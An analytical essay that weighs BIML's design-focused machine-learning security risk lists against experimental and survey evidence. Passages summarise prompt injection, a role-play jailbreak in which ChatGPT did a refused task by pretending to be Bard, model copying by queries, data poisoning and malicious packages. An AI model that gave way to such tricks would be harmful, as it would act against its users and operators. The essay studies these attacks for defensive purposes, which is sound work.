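Open Philanthropy granted BIML $150,000. The grant text, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning*, lists three tasks: a taxonomy of known attacks, work on a hypothesis about representation and risk, and an architectural risk analysis. The funder's team on risks from advanced AI hoped the research would "help advance the field of machine learning security", and gave no more specific reason. None of the tasks involved attacking a model, so BIML had not promised its funder any attack experiments.

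The abstract of McGraw's 2024 NDSS talk on the LLM risk analysis mentions no experiments. Purdue University's security research center scheduled a talk on BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* for November 11, 2026. The security technologist Bruce Schneier had already recommended that report in *On AI Security* (2026), where he called it a "Good report" and reprinted its summary but did not explain why he liked it.

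Some researchers who work on similar topics don't cite BIML. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) examined the parts of an AI system at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. They cite Mauri and Damiani's adaptation of STRIDE but nothing by BIML, possibly because they concentrate on ordinary computer break-ins and supply chains, while BIML concentrates on learning.

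The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites MITRE's and OWASP's catalogs as examples of prominent frameworks but criticizes both for paying too little attention to the stages of a system's life. BIML's list covers these stages better because it follows a system from raw data to outputs.

### What one survey did with the top ten

Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, reviewed 141 papers on how to build secure software that contains ML. They cite three BIML publications and reprint the 2020 top ten risks in a table, with credit. They also say that BIML mostly discusses the risks in general terms and that its analysis lacks "an in-depth consideration to design, implement and field" ML systems.

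The second criticism is surprising because design is BIML's main subject. Chen and Babar don't elaborate, but their own survey suggests what they wanted. For each attack, they record the stage of development when it happens, the type of model, the kind of harm and any defense researchers tested. They then review what developers can do at each stage, such as checking training data or monitoring a system after release. Like Shostack, they seem to have wanted something developers could use more easily, and they did not ask BIML for experiments.

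Chen and Babar say their discussion covers and extends BIML's risks. It does so for poisoning, doctored inputs and attacks through pretrained models. However, their taxonomy of attacks has no category for overfitting or for results that nobody can reproduce, both in BIML's top ten. These risks are not attacks, so turning BIML's list into a list of attacks leaves them out.

### What the analyses do not measure

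No critic appears to have objected in print to the lack of experiments, but the limitation is visible in BIML's documents. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) points out that organizations use risk assessments to decide where to spend money on security. BIML's lists are of limited help with that decision.

BIML ranked data poisoning second in 2020, for example. A company would want to know how often poisoning works against its kind of model, how much data an attacker must corrupt, what that would cost and how likely anyone is to try, but BIML gives none of these figures. It also hasn't published a test of whether its top ten are the right ten. It could test this by comparing the ranking with recorded incidents, or by asking a separate group of experts to rank the same 78 risks without seeing BIML's choices.

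Measurements could change the advice. Chen and Babar describe two studies that found poisoning can be much harder when developers train a model with stochastic gradient descent, a common method that adjusts the model in small steps. A company that uses this method might reasonably rank poisoning lower among its risks.

Experiments also bear on BIML's warning about confidence scores. An engineer who heeded it might hide the score and return only the answer. But Chen and Babar cite researchers who fooled models, or worked out whether a particular record was in the training data, when the attacker saw only the answer. Another team found that hiding the scores did not help prevent attackers from copying a model. The engineer could therefore give up a useful feature and gain little protection. Measuring how much protection hiding the score gives requires an experiment, because a list of risks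 cannot show it.

BIML uses other people's experiments. McGraw told Farrow that BIML keeps an annotated bibliography of hundreds of papers and picks five to read first. On recursive pollution, he pointed to a paper by Shumailov. When Farrow described Nicholas Carlini's extraction of near-exact copies of paintings from image models, McGraw agreed that the same could be done with text and said Carlini had published a paper on it. BIML's risks therefore have some experimental support, but BIML hasn't shown how it got from that evidence to its ranking.

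### McGraw's case for studying design

McGraw has not answered this objection directly, but he has often explained why he puts design ahead of attacks. His first argument draws on his team's work at Cigital. In 1995 the team had a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to automatically find buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write outside the memory set aside for it. The team began by running programs and later moved to analyzing their code. McGraw thinks AI security has yet to make a similar move because, as BIML put it in 2026, most of the discussion is still about prompt injection and red-teaming.

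Prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads, also illustrates McGraw's second argument, that attacks exploit weaknesses in the design. In episode 157 of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, he explained that an LLM receives its instructions and its data through the same channel and can't tell them apart. If a developer blocks one malicious phrase, an attacker can try another, because the weakness is still there. His guest Tim Schulz, who founded Verizon's AI red team, was more hopeful. He expected that today's prompt injections would soon stop working and that new kinds of attack, requiring more skill, would appear.

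McGraw's third argument is that passing a test is weak evidence of security. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he told Farrow, referring to penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. He was angry that the White House had backed a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference where people would attack AI models. In episode 154 of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, he called many AI evaluations and red-team reports "fancy badnessometers". A badness-o-meter, a term he has used since the 2000s, can show that a system is bad, but a reading of zero means almost nothing because the testers may have missed the flaw.

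He also argued to Farrow that researchers can't properly test hypotheses about LLMs, such as how a different dataset would change a model, because building two models just to compare them costs too much.

### Does this answer the objection?

McGraw is right that passing a test doesn't prove a system secure. Chen and Babar's finding that research concentrated on data and algorithms also supports his view of the field. Only seven of the 52 papers on threats in their survey dealt with the wider system.

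But McGraw's argument about testing doesn't justify BIML's ranking. A company can accept that no test will certify its chatbot as secure and still want to know which of two attacks succeeds more often. The risk lists also have the weakness he sees in red-teaming, because a team could check all 81 risks, find nothing wrong and still have an insecure system.

The cost argument applies to experiments that require training a large model from scratch, and many attack experiments don't. Chen and Babar describe researchers who copied models on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services just by sending them queries. McGraw himself told Farrow about getting ChatGPT to do something it had refused by asking it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot. Trying that trick a few hundred times and counting the successes would cost very little.

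The argument is stronger for recursive pollution, BIML's top risk of 2024, because a full test would mean training several generations of models on each other's output. More evidence would also help most here. Gadi Evron, the founder of an AI security company, told McGraw on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that he expects the problem to "solve itself", because there is so much money in AI that companies that ignore it will fall behind. McGraw replied that bland output can sell very well, as television does, so competition may not fix the problem. He also complained that academics study the final collapse of a model and neglect the damage along the way. Measuring that damage in successive models and finding out whether customers notice it would help settle the disagreement.

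Schulz's interview shows why a designer needs measurements too. He and McGraw both want security teams to look inside models. Schulz cited research by the AI company Anthropic on linear probes, simple detectors that look for a particular concept in a model's internal activity. He said they were much better at catching abuse than filters placed outside the model. That supports McGraw's preference for working on the inside, but researchers could learn it only by testing both. Schulz also pointed out that nobody would accept a perfect defense that added a minute to every request, so a designer has to know how much each defense slows the system. Both men have an interest in the approach, since Schulz runs Starseer, which sells tools for inspecting models, and McGraw sits on its advisory board.

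### Which attacks do practitioners meet?

Laboratory success rates would still leave out how often anyone tries an attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with ML and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes. The researchers then sorted their descriptions:

| What the 24 people described | Replies |
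|---|---|
| Attacks on ML: three with misleading inputs, two on training data | 5 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| No details, or too vague to classify | 9 |

Even some of the five ML attacks were ambiguous. Two involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, a business partner's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work.

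When Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security challenges, answers about ordinary security outnumbered answers about attacks on ML by 35 to 21. Data problems came up most often, with 52 mentions. BIML also puts data first, but the survey only weakly supports that because many of the answers about data were vague. "Data security", for example, could mean protection against poisoning or against laptop theft.

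The survey results fit BIML's broad definition of security better than its ranking. BIML ranked doctored inputs first in 2020, yet only three of the 139 people surveyed described such an attack, and two of those may have been accidents. Some respondents thought that a model fooled by altered inputs might be overfitted, and another described something like poisoning that turned out to be a badly configured filter. BIML's definition covers failures like these because it doesn't require an attacker.

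The survey can't show how common attacks are today. It predates ChatGPT, and the researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online communities. People may also miss some attacks, such as someone copying a model. A rare attack could still deserve first place if it did enough damage, but BIML would need to estimate that damage.

Newer incidents also suggest that ordinary computer security matters. Smith and Ingram argue that breaking into the computers around a model is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that academics study, if the attacker can get access. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for building models, and it stole data from people who installed it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face that could run an attacker's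 code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. BIML's attack taxonomy deliberately leaves out software frameworks, so a company that relied on it alone could miss attacks like the one on PyTorch.

Attacks through a model's input have also become more practical. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, that could leak data through the documents the assistant consults. BIML's 2024 top ten covers this kind of attack under prompt manipulation.

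These cases partly support McGraw. An attack that works in the laboratory may fail against a real product, and *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) cites earlier work on that gap. Like McGraw, Smith and Ingram want security considered early in a system's life, but they also call red-teaming promising. They complain that most of it examines only the model, and they want testers to attack the whole system.

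### RAND's combination of design and testing

In RAND's July 2026 report on vulnerabilities, Alhajjar and colleagues go further in combining the two approaches. Like BIML, they review systems component by component, but they split each system into finer parts, including the network's layers and the step that cuts text into pieces.

Unlike BIML, Alhajjar and colleagues also recommend testing with malicious prompts, simulations and large-scale studies of how models behave, because generative models are partly random. The same malicious prompt may fail nine times and work the tenth. This strengthens McGraw's point that a test that finds no successful attack proves little, since the testers may have stopped after the ninth attempt. It is also a good reason to measure success rates. An attack that works one time in ten is a serious threat if the attacker can keep trying, and a team that knows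 the rate can decide how many attempts to allow.
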